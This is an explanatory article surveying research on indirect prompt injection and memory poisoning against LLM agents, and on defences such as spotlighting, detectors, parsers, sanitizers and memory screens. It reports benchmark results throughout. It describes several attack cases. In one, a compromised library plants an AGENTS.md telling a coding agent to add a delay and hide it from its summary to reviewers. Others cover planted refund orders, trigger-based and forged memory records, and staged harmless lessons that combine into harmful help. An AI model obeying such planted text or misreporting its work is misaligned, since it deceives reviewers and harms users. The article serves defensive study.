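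Hidden instructions can also manipulate the reports an agent writes. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, a compromised code library created an AGENTS.md file when it detected that it was running inside Codex. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs and to leave this out of the agent's summary for human reviewers. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds little to the existing risk from a compromised library. That is reasonable as regards what the library can do, since it can already run harmful code. But the misleading summary adds another risk, because a reviewer who relies on it would miss the delay unless they also read the code.

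Asking the user before the agent acts avoids the delay, if the question includes the facts needed to decide. Cursor asked before sending the login key, but hid the key in its request for approval. For the shop, a useful question would give the amount, the card number and the ticket that led to the refund. The shop's code can take these details from the proposed tool call and the order record, so the manager doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

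## How can a tool's output be screened before the agent reads it?

Screening a tool's output tries to stop the agent from treating the stranger's ticket as an order, so it acts earlier than asking the manager to approve the £200 refund. The screen can mark the text as data, detect and reject planted instructions, extract only the facts the agent needs, or rewrite the text without the instruction. Researchers have tested all four approaches mainly on one benchmark, AgentDojo.

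### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an office task in which the user asks how many appointments she has on 15 May 2024 and requests a summary of each. The agent calls a calendar tool, which returns the day's events. In the attacked version, one event's description also contains an instruction to email a stranger.

Ordinary code then checks the result. One function tests whether the agent completed the user's task, and another tests whether it carried out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

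The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's tasks. Pairing each user task with every attacker's task of the same kind gave 629 cases: 40 × 6 for office work, 21 × 5 for Slack messaging, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark has since grown to over 900 cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

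AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and two measures of utility. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

The standard attack imitates an important message from the user, asking the agent to do another job first. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 48% of cases overall and 92% of Slack cases, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return.

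### Marking text as data

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to mark outside text. In each, the system's instructions tell the model how to recognise the marked text and not to obey anything in it. If a ticket begins "My parcel arrived late", the model receives one of these:

| Method | Text in the prompt |
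|---|---|
| Delimiting: symbols around the text | `<<My parcel arrived late>>` |
| Datamarking: a symbol between words | `My^parcel^arrived^late` |
| Encoding: here base64, a standard code for data | `TXkgcGFyY2VsIGFycml2ZWQgbGF0ZQ==` |

Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded 50 to 60% of the time. Warning the model about such attacks made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

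Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tests.

Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can write them too. They suggest choosing a new random mark for each request. Five symbols drawn from a set of 30, for example, give $30^5$, or about 24 million, possible marks.

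AgentDojo nevertheless implements the delimiter version of spotlighting, so many later results for "spotlighting" describe its weakest form. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that this version reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo only from 58% to 42%, and lowered benign utility from 83% to 72%. Repeating the user's request after every tool output cut the success rate to 28% without lowering benign utility, although Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that this defense would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

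Nobody fully understands why marking works. Hines and colleagues suspect that it moves the outside text into a different region of the model's internal representation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a different explanation for its version, which inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to the paper, the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection, and the method would probably work poorly in some languages.

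If that explanation is right, the label may affect the model mainly by disrupting the attacker's wording. That would help explain why delimiters, which leave the wording intact, have so little effect. It would also fit the finding by Ye and colleagues that speaker markers barely change how a model represents the text inside them.

Developers can also use the conversation format to separate the user's task from tool results, and train the model to respect the separation. Tests in *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models against prompt injection, put the user's task in user messages and tool results in a separate "input" role.

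### Detecting planted instructions

A detector classifies a tool output, such as a ticket written by a stranger, before the agent sees it. If the detector judges the ticket malicious, the agent receives an error message or nothing. Otherwise, the agent receives the full ticket.

The simplest detectors search for known phrases. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran one on 8,276 attacks from three published collections. The detector caught about 92% of those that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler ones without such wording.

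Trained classifiers handle new wording better because they learn from labelled examples. One from the company ProtectAI has become a standard comparison on AgentDojo, where the software stops the agent if the classifier flags anything. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, this classifier cut the attack success rate from 58% to 8%. It also cut benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes with no attacker present, from 83% to 41%.

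A detector that scores well on its own test data can fail on other data. Munirathinam's detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, scored perfectly on a test set generated for the same project. In a new set of 50 business documents, it missed all 30 that contained an injection. Another detector, which compares text with known attacks, caught many more attacks in one collection, but it also raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless texts that use words typical of attacks.

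*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's tendency to follow planted instructions to detect them. The software tells a separate detection model to repeat a secret key, such as a random string of seven characters, and to ignore the text that follows. Then it adds the tool output, such as a support ticket. If the ticket only complains about a late parcel, the model should return the key. If the ticket also contains an order to issue a refund, the model may follow that order and fail to return the key, so the software treats a missing key as a sign of an injection.

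An ordinary model makes a poor detector of this kind because it sometimes resists the injection and repeats the key anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be easier to distract. They also wanted it to catch attackers who know about the test, so they framed the training as a game:

$$\min_{g}\left[\frac{1}{|D_t||D_e|}\sum_{t,e}\max_{x_c}\Big(-\ell\big(k,g(s_d\Vert x_c)\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(y_e,f(s_t\Vert x_c)\big)\Big)+\frac{\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{t}\ell\big(k,g(s_d\Vert x_t)\big)\right]$$

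Here $g$ is the detection model, $f$ is the model that does the user's work, $k$ is the key, and $s_d$ is the instruction to repeat the key. The clean text is $x_t$ and the attacked text is $x_c$. The application's own instruction is $s_t$, the output the attacker wants is $y_e$, and $\Vert$ joins two texts. The loss $\ell$ is small when a model is likely to produce the desired output. The sums run over a set of user tasks $D_t$ and a set of attacker tasks $D_e$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

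The inner part, $\max_{x_c}$, represents the attacker, who looks for a text that leaves the key intact and still makes $f$ produce $y_e$. The outer part, $\min_g$, represents the defender, who adjusts $g$ so that it loses the key on attacked text but returns it on clean text. Training alternates between the two for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the key is a single token, so that $\ell=-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that $g$ returns it. With $\beta$ set to 1 and the term for $f$ left out, a $p$ of 0.9 for both attacked and clean text gives an objective of −0.11 + 0.11 = 0, and the test can't distinguish the two. If training lowers $p$ to 0.01 on attacked text and raises it to 0.95 on clean text, the objective falls to −4.61 + 0.05 = −4.56.

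Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including summarising and spotting spam, with 35,700 attacked texts. Its false positive rate was close to zero, and it missed at most 7% of attacks of any kind. The same test with an untrained model had a false positive rate of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of attacks made by automatic optimisation.

DataSentinel works less well when the attacker wants the model to do the same kind of task but get a wrong result. For example, a spammer may want a spam filter to label a spam message harmless. Such a message needs no injected instruction, so nothing stops the detection model from repeating the key. The false 24-hour refund page would probably pass for the same reason.

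### Extracting only what the task needs

Detectors pass or block a tool's whole output, but an agent often needs only a small part of it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method that extracts that part and discards the rest.

Suppose the shop's agent needs to find out when order 4417 will arrive. When it calls the order tool, the software first prompts the model to specify which data it expects, in which format, and within which limits. The model might specify one delivery date, written as year, month and day. The tool then returns the full record, including the customer's phone number and a delivery note in which a stranger has typed a false refund approval. A model extracts only what matches the specification, in a separate step called ParseData. The agent receives "delivery date: 2026-12-09" without the note.

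Extracting only the needed data doesn't work when the task requires a long text, such as an email that the user wants summarised, because the injection may be part of that text. Yu and colleagues therefore add a step called CheckTool, in which the software shows the tool's output to a model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. A description of a meeting, for example, shouldn't make it send an email. The text goes to the agent if no call follows. Otherwise, the software either rejects the text or has the model remove the words that triggered the call. If a calendar entry reads "Introductory meeting with the clients" and then orders the model to email a stranger, removing the order leaves only the meeting description.

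The results below are for AgentDojo's standard attack. Each cell gives benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate.

| Screen | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 56% / 26% | 49% / 35% / 22% | 84% / 66% / 30% |
| Delimiters | 70% / 59% / 23% | 51% / 35% / 13% | 80% / 67% / 25% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 39% / 31% / 4% | 34% / 25% / 5% | 37% / 36% / 6% |
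| ParseData | 55% / 54% / 5% | 38% / 33% / 2% | 64% / 59% / 2% |
| CheckTool | 54% / 53% / 2% | 33% / 35% / 2% | 42% / 58% / 2% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48% / 52% / 0.5% | 29% / 26% / 0% | 45% / 47% / 0.1% |

ParseData alone stopped about as many attacks as the detector or more, and with two of the three models it let the agents complete far more tasks. Adding CheckTool stopped nearly all the remaining attacks, but Qwen3-32B then completed only 45% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 84% without screening. CheckTool caused much of this loss by treating ordinary data as a trigger and deleting text the agent needed. Yu and colleagues found that models that reasoned at greater length made this mistake more often, whereas ParseData improved with reasoning ability.

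Giving the parser the whole conversation also helped only some models. Qwen's benign utility rose from 64% to 72%, but Llama's fell from 38% to 26%, perhaps because Llama handled the extra text poorly.

A format check can't verify that a value is true. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to pay a doctor. If a stranger has planted a false email address for the doctor, ParseData passes it on because it has the right format, and CheckTool detects no unexpected tool call because the agent was going to make a payment anyway. AgentDojo mainly tests whether an attacker can trigger unauthorised actions, so the near-zero rates in the table don't cover this attack.

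### Rewriting the output

Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a model, which they call a firewall, on each side of the tool. One of these, the Minimizer, checks what the agent sends to the tool and removes private information that the user's task doesn't require. If the agent tries to send a courier the order number and the customer's card number, only the order number should get through.

The Sanitizer receives the user's task and the tool's output, and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injection. It should keep the complaint about the late parcel in the stranger's ticket and drop the sentence about a refund. Unlike CheckTool, it doesn't first check whether the text triggers a tool call. It also differs from PromptArmor, an earlier defence in which a model identifies the injected passage and software deletes it.

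These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Firewall | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | 58% | 59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack, and the agent completed more tasks under attack with it than without screening. Adding the Minimizer brought no improvement here and lowered benign utility by 16 points, because it sometimes removed details that the tool needed. The Minimizer might still be useful where a leak matters more than a failed task.

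It is less clear whether the Sanitizer itself reduces benign utility, which was 9 points lower with it but with overlapping margins of error. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer. They traced two of these failures to text that the Sanitizer had removed and attributed the other seven to the agent.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a test of customer-service conversations. The Sanitizer cut the attacks' success rate from 56% to 0% without lowering utility. On Agent Security Bench it cut the rate from 69% to 16%, which does not support the paper's claim of perfect security on all four of its benchmarks. The researchers attribute the remaining 16% to the benchmark, which counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when their output looks harmless.

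### What the benchmarks get wrong

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found several faults in the tests on which their own method does very well. One is that the injection in some AgentDojo cases replaces information the agent needs. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the attacker's text overwrites the items and the amount. Even a perfect screen can't restore the amount, so the agent fails the task.

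Some of AgentDojo's scoring is also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent has to send a colleague a summary, but it fails if it also sends a second message, because the code checks for exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such faults, GPT-4o's utility under attack, with no screening, rose from 61% to 72%. Some of the utility loss that earlier studies attributed to attacks therefore came from the scoring.

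Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. It adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen, then counts the use of one as a successful injection. When the agent could choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the success rate fell from 74% to 9%. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure utility, so a screen that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend replacing these two benchmarks with a corrected version of AgentDojo.

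The attacks are also too easy. Many use fixed tags or phrases that a capable model recognises. The Sanitizer's model was about as confident in its output when the text contained an injection as when it was clean, which is consistent with the injections being easy to spot. A result of 0% therefore mostly shows that the Sanitizer removes obvious injections. Stronger attacks by the same researchers succeeded in 30% of Slack cases.

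### Screenshots and long documents

AgentDojo's tool outputs are text, and its tasks involve at most about 7,000 tokens of data, so its results don't show how well a screen handles pictures, recordings or a 300-page report. Length could matter because Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with success rates of up to 70%. A detector that reads only the beginning of a long document would miss the injections most likely to succeed.

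Some web agents work from screenshots, which a text detector can't process. Munirathinam lists a 2026 detector, SnapGuard, that classifies the image, and another, WebSentinel, that locates the injected part of a web page.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) defends against attacks by turning untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. Its test combines four kinds of document (an article, some code, a CV and an email) with 14 unauthorised tool calls and seven styles of attack, which gives 392 trials for each model and each way of supplying the text. The model also has to answer three factual questions about the document correctly, which would show if the text had become harder to read. The conversion keeps the attacker's words from reaching the model as ordinary text tokens, but a model that reads pictures well can presumably read a command in one too.

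### When the text is supposed to contain instructions

In most of these tests, any instruction in a tool's output comes from the attacker, so a screen can score well by flagging every instruction. Real outputs contain many legitimate instructions. A checkout page may require the customer to log in first, a manual consists largely of commands, and a colleague may ask by email for a report by Friday.

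Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a benchmark around such cases. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands. In each, the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party to finish. The attacker can write only in places that strangers could plausibly reach, such as an advertising banner on a web page. These are the results for GPT-4o:

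| Screen | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Delimiters | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |

With ProtectAI's detector, the agent completed no tasks when there was no attack. PIGuard did little better, although its developers designed it to reduce false alarms. Both detectors flagged the helpful instructions as injections.

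Meta's detector PromptGuard2 let the helpful instructions through, but it missed many attacks. When it did catch one, the software discarded the whole output, including information the agent needed. This explains why utility fell from 60% to 21% under attack.

Delimiters left utility almost unchanged. The agent evidently still followed helpful instructions inside the marked text, even though it had been told to ignore them. It therefore did not treat the marking as a firm rule, and more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Results also varied by model. With delimiters, the attack success rate fell from 12% to 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but rose from 12% to 15% for Llama 3.3 70B.

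Li and colleagues chose slightly older models for these comparisons because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, which a real shop might not allow.

Code repositories cause the same difficulty, because READMEs normally include instructions to install packages and run scripts. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, collected 500 real README files and made harmless and malicious versions of each. They tested 12 scanners from a standard toolkit and six detectors built on large language models. None reliably detected the planted instructions without flagging an unacceptable number of harmless files. One scanner, for instance, blocks executable code, which installation instructions almost always need.

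When Kao and colleagues asked 15 students to review three files each for clarity, none identified a planted instruction as suspicious either. The students weren't looking for attacks, so a security reviewer might do better.

Datamarking can change the meaning of code, because it puts marks between words and a program's meaning depends on its spaces and symbols. Hines and colleagues note that datamarking may not suit such text. They recommend encoding it instead, if the model can decode it accurately.

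Li and colleagues tested ten defences, none of them a parser or a firewall, but their mix of tasks suggests where these would struggle. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. In 18, the request specifies everything. In 30, the action is clear, but details such as an amount or an address have to come from what the agent reads. A parser suits these tasks, as long as the details are true. In the remaining 12, what the agent reads also determines what it should do. A parser that extracts only dates and addresses would discard the instruction the agent needs, and one that passes on instructions would also let the attacker's through.

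CheckTool would probably fail on the same 12 tasks, because a legitimate instruction to log in should trigger a tool call, which CheckTool treats as evidence of an attack. The Sanitizer has a better chance because it has access to the user's task. If the user wants to buy a kettle, an instruction to log in first clearly serves that task, but an order to email the customer list doesn't.

Knowing the user's task helps less with screening when the user's instruction is vague. Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent to deal with a supplier's email, which contains requests for the serial numbers of the broken kettles and for payment of an invoice to a new bank account. Both requests fit the manager's instruction, but the second could come from someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox. Hines and colleagues point out that a request to transfer money can be harmless when it comes from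 the user and an attack when it comes from a document, even if the wording is identical.

A screen that reads only the email's text therefore can't settle the question. The shop's software can help by checking its records for who sent the email and whether the supplier has used that account before. It could also pass on the request for serial numbers and hold the payment until the manager has phoned the supplier.

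## How do planted examples and memories mislead a model, and how can a store be screened?

A worked example, such as the old ticket in which a clerk skips the order-number check, can mislead a model without containing a request, whereas the supplier's email contained one that the manager could question.

This happens because a language model continues the pattern in its prompt. Researchers call the ability in-context learning: the model works out a task from a few examples, while its parameters stay the same. When the task is to choose a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, the model's choice is

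$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{c}\;p\big(c\mid s(x_1,y_1),\dots,s(x_N,y_N),\,x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the new review, $c$ is a possible label, and $s(x_i,y_i)$ is an example review and its label, formatted with a fixed template. The probability depends on both the examples and the new review, so an attacker can change the answer by changing only an example.

### Altered examples and hidden triggers

*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests how small such a change can be. Its method, advICL, alters letters and words in the examples but leaves the labels and the new text alone. Each altered example must stay close in meaning to the original, with a similarity score of at least 0.8. The attacker needs to see the model's output scores to tell whether each change makes the correct label less likely.

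With eight examples, the attack cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy at sorting texts by topic from 77.8% to 1.8%. On texts the model had sorted correctly before, the attack succeeded 97.72% of the time with eight examples and 59.39% with one. More examples usually help a model, but they also give an attacker more text to alter. The attack was weaker on film reviews, where it succeeded 56% of the time with eight examples.

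These alterations targeted one known input at a time. An example store is used for many questions the attacker hasn't seen, so Wang and colleagues also tuned a set of examples against several inputs at once. On new texts from the same topic-sorting task, this attack succeeded 72.32% of the time.

In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) describe ICLAttack, an attack that contains no misspelt words for a screen to find. They added an ordinary sentence about watching a 3D film to some of the negative reviews among the examples, and kept the correct labels. The model learned to associate the sentence with "negative". When a positive review contained the same sentence, the model labelled it negative. It labelled reviews without the sentence about as accurately as before.

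Every label in the store is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Across three datasets, the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time on average against the OPT family of models. In another version, the trigger is the wording of the template, so the user's text doesn't need to contain anything unusual.

Both versions assume that the attacker controls how the application builds its prompts. An attacker with that access could rewrite the instructions instead, although altered examples would be harder to notice. The models tested are also several generations old. The experiments remain relevant because many agents now choose their own examples from a store that other people can influence.

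### Agents that imitate their own records

An agent with memory saves a record of each job and retrieves similar records when a new job arrives. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes the cycle in two steps:

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t),\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

Before session $t$, the software retrieves records $c_t$ relevant to the task $x_t$ from the memory $M_{t-1}$. After the session, it updates the memory using the session history $\tau_t$, which includes the tool outputs that the agent read. A stranger's text in one tool output can therefore enter the memory, and the software can retrieve it weeks later as if it were the agent's own experience.

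Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents for simulated driving, question answering and health records. They planted records that each combined a normal request, a short trigger phrase and a harmful action, such as a sudden stop. They tuned the trigger so that the vector of any request containing it is far from those of ordinary requests and closest to those of the planted records. The attacker therefore needs to plant only as many records as the agent retrieves for one request, which is a small number however large the store is.

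The researchers planted 20 records among 23,000 for the driving agent, 4 among 10,000 for question answering, and 2 among about 700 for health records. They describe this as under 0.1% of entries, but the share for health records is about 0.3%. The attack had its intended effect in 62.6% of tests, while accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point. In 81.2% of tests, every record the agent retrieved was planted. In those tests, a voting defence such as RobustRAG would have no genuine records to count.

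This attack requires write access to the store and a copy of the embedding model, although the triggers often worked on other embedding models too. The trigger must also appear in the victim's request, which an outsider can't easily arrange.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user can plant records without direct access to an agent's memory. In one test of their attack, MINJA, the attacker asks a health-records agent about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now under patient B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, and the software saves the exchange. Over several more requests, the attacker shortens the note, and the agent supplies the missing part by imitating its saved records. The final record contains a normal question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B's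 prescriptions.

The agent produced the attacker's intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests, and this reasoning was stored in its memory. When a victim later asked about the same patient, drug, product or term, the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. The attack needs no trigger, but the attacker and the victim must share a memory.

The tests also began with almost empty memories, which favours the attacker. A store with many harmless requests from other users has some protection, but only for some tasks. In one set of health records, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of these requests rose from 25 to 100. In another set, and with a shopping agent, the rate stayed above 80%.

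A planted record can also arrive in a file. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) gave a data-analysis agent a project document containing code. The agent ran the code, which built a store of 100 honest records and 10 false ones. The false records described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed, as successful and safe practice. Across 12 ordinary requests, the false records made up 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (48%), although they were 9% of the store.

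This test measured retrieval, not whether the agent then took the shortcuts. The attacker also needs an agent that will run code from a document, and such an agent is already exposed to worse attacks. The planted memory can influence later users long after the agent has finished with the document.

The false records in MemoryGraft recommend an action. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, FARMA, that instead forges records of work the agent has supposedly already done. A forged entry states that an earlier step checked a batch of patient data, so the agent imports the data without checking it. The attacker adds further entries that cite the earlier ones, so that a single false claim starts to look like established practice. The attacker needs write access to the memory, for example through a compromised plugin or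 a store that several agents share.

### Shared prompts, skills and real products

Many developers and users also copy prompts, examples and skills from other people. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) studies the effects of bad examples in shared prompts. A system prompt holds an application's standing instructions, so a bad example there can affect every user.

Some of the examples had correct answers but faulty reasoning. In one, the reasoning is that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. A model that learns from this to treat the digits after the point as a whole number will wrongly rank 7.18 above 7.8. A reviewer who checked only the answers would approve the example. In the tests, such reasoning misled GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 most, large reasoning models less, and a smaller reasoning model very little. Spelling out the correct steps in the user's question prevented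 the arithmetic mistake, but hints about what to look for didn't prevent mistakes in searching code for security flaws.

The evidence about shared prompts is thin. Guo and Cai rate each attack as highly, partly or not effective but give no success rates. They name app stores as a way to spread a poisoned prompt but don't document a real case. Skill registries have at least one documented case, in which Levi found nine malicious skills on ClawdHub, though without a confirmed loss.

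Karamchandani and colleagues cite SpAIware, a demonstration in which an indirect prompt injection wrote false entries into ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, now includes memory poisoning among the main risks for agents.

### Deciding what may enter the store

The simplest way to screen a store is to check each request before the software saves it. Dong and colleagues used two prompts to ask GPT-4o to flag MINJA's requests. One was written for the health-records attack, and the other asked about any potential risk.

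| Agent | Attack requests flagged, specific prompt | Attack requests flagged, general prompt | Harmless requests flagged, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III data | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Health records, eICU data | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific prompt worked almost perfectly against the attack it described but caught none of the others. The general prompt caught some instances of every attack, but missed most of those on the shopping and question-answering agents. With one set of health records, it also flagged two thirds of the harmless requests, which would keep most of the useful experience out of the memory.

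Another check saves a record only if the task went well. This keeps out records of ordinary failures but not MINJA's records, because the attacker is the user who decides whether the result was satisfactory. The shopping agent saved only requests it had carried out correctly, yet the attack on its GPT-4o version succeeded 98.9% of the time.

*MemGuard* (2026) gives the judgement to a separate verifier and stores the result with the record. The software can then rank a doubtful record lower, link it to records that contradict it, or retire it when it becomes outdated. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, agents' completion rate was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points higher with this system than with the best earlier memory system tested. These results measure ordinary performance and don't show how well the system resists attack.

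A shop could avoid much of the problem by giving each customer a separate memory. A stranger's records would then reach another customer only if the stranger took over that customer's account. However, the agent could no longer use what it learned from one customer's broken kettle to help the next customer with theirs.

### What a record's origin shows

Where many users share a store, the software can record who or what created each entry. Srivastava and He propose that an agent sign each record with a private key once the task is complete and the result has passed a check. The software would then discard any retrieved record without a valid signature. The false records in their attack would fail this test, provided code from a document can't use the key. They haven't tested the proposal.

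Signing wouldn't stop MINJA, because the agent writes the false records itself, so they would carry valid signatures. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested several defences against forged reasoning and found that attacks still succeeded 99 to 100% of the time when signing was the only defence.

A source label is even less reliable if whoever writes an entry can also fill in its label. FARMA's forged entries listed the agent as their source and were marked "verified", so a check that relied on these fields accepted them. The software that saves the entry has to set the label.

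In the same tests, an agent that ignored its memory and repeated every safety check stopped all the attacks. But it also repeated the checks it could legitimately have skipped, which defeats the purpose of remembering them. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* proposes verifying that the remembered work took place. This method was as secure as constant rechecking and still allowed the legitimate skips. For the shop, it could mean looking in the order system's own log before accepting a note that somebody has already checked order 4417.

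### Comparing a record with its peers

Many records describe habits or judgements that cannot be checked against a log. *A-MemGuard* (2025) instead compares each record with similar ones. A model writes out the reasoning that each retrieved record would lead to on the current task, and the system looks for reasoning that differs from the consensus. For example, if four old tickets lead the agent to check the order number and a fifth leads straight to a refund, the system would flag the fifth. It stores lessons about such failures separately so that the agent can avoid repeating them.

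According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and slows the agent by about 15%. Later tests by other researchers were much less favourable. *MAFIA* (2026), which presents a newer attack on shared memories, ran A-MemGuard's official code on health records, with four records retrieved for each of 103 requests. A-MemGuard flagged 72 to 81% of the planted records retrieved, but also 41 to 48% of the genuine ones.

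If a screen wrongly flags 45% of legitimate records and its errors are independent, three legitimate records would all pass only about 17% of the time ($0.55^3$). The agent would lose much of the experience its memory is supposed to provide. A wrongly flagged record could also become a lesson that steers the agent away from correct actions.

Peer comparison also requires at least two retrieved records. *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard to a different memory system and had to skip the comparison whenever the agent retrieved only one. For example, a shop that has dealt with a particular fault only once has no other ticket to compare with that one.

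Karamchandani and colleagues used FARMA to attack the consensus itself. They planted three forged entries and then ten more that cited the earlier ones. One forgery among five retrieved records is an outlier, but if four of the five are forged, the honest record becomes the outlier. They ran 50 trials for each task and counted an attack as successful only if the agent had behaved safely with an empty memory. These are the success rates with GPT-4o-mini:

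| Task | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing health records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answering questions | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

A-MemGuard made no difference to the health-records attack, even in a more compute-intensive version with a language model as the judge. The other two tasks were harder to attack in the first place because the agent could also see search results or product listings, while nothing else in the health-records prompt contradicted the forged memory.

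Karamchandani and colleagues say that A-MemGuard catches attacks that plant only a few records, such as MemoryGraft. That is plausible, since isolated records would stand out, but the researchers didn't test it. MemoryGraft's false records also made up almost half of what the agent retrieved, so they might have been the majority for some requests.

SENTINEL, the researchers' own defence, checks entries when the software stores them and when it retrieves them. Its main component scores each entry on five signs of forgery and rejects it if the average is above 0.5. One sign is a claim to follow more earlier cases than the store contains. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 honest records. However, the researchers based its list of suspicious phrases on their own attack, and the main component gave little protection when they reworded the attack to avoid those phrases.

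It is easier for an attacker to reword records than to hide that many arrived together. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das therefore look for signs of coordination in the records' metadata. In the shop's store, thirteen entries from one new account within an hour would look suspicious even if each one sounded natural. An attacker who spaces out the entries or uses several accounts would be harder to spot.

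### Harmless records that combine

All these screens look for something wrong with a record or a group of records. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoBreak, an attack on agents that turn completed tasks into general lessons for later use. Each record in the attack is meant to be harmless.

EvoBreak starts with a harmful request that the agent would probably refuse. It gives the agent a harmless task related to one part of the request, reads the lesson that the agent saves, and chooses the next task to fill in what is still missing. Once the lessons cover enough of the request, it opens a new session and rewords the request to fit them. The attacker can't edit the memory but must be able to read the lessons that its own tasks produce, and many products wouldn't allow that access.

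On average, the attack succeeded 86.12% of the time across two models, two agent designs and two sets of harmful requests. The rewording explains only part of this. On one set of requests, with Llama-3.1-8B, the reworded request succeeded 26 to 31% of the time without the saved lessons and 87 to 91% with them. When Yan and colleagues removed some of the lessons before the final request, the attack succeeded much less often if only a few remained, and the success rate rose fastest when the set was nearly complete.

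Yan and colleagues trained EvoBreak to choose tasks and produce lessons that a separate model would judge harmless one at a time. A gate that checks each lesson as it arrives would therefore approve most or all of them. Peer comparison would probably do no better, because the lessons don't contradict one another. They didn't test any memory screens, so we don't know how well one would work in practice.

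Their results suggest that a screen could examine all the retrieved lessons together with the new request. The classifier that read a request and a web page together similarly caught pairs that a page-only check missed. The screen might not need to find every lesson, since removing some of them weakened the attack. A check on the finished reply could also detect the harmful answer.

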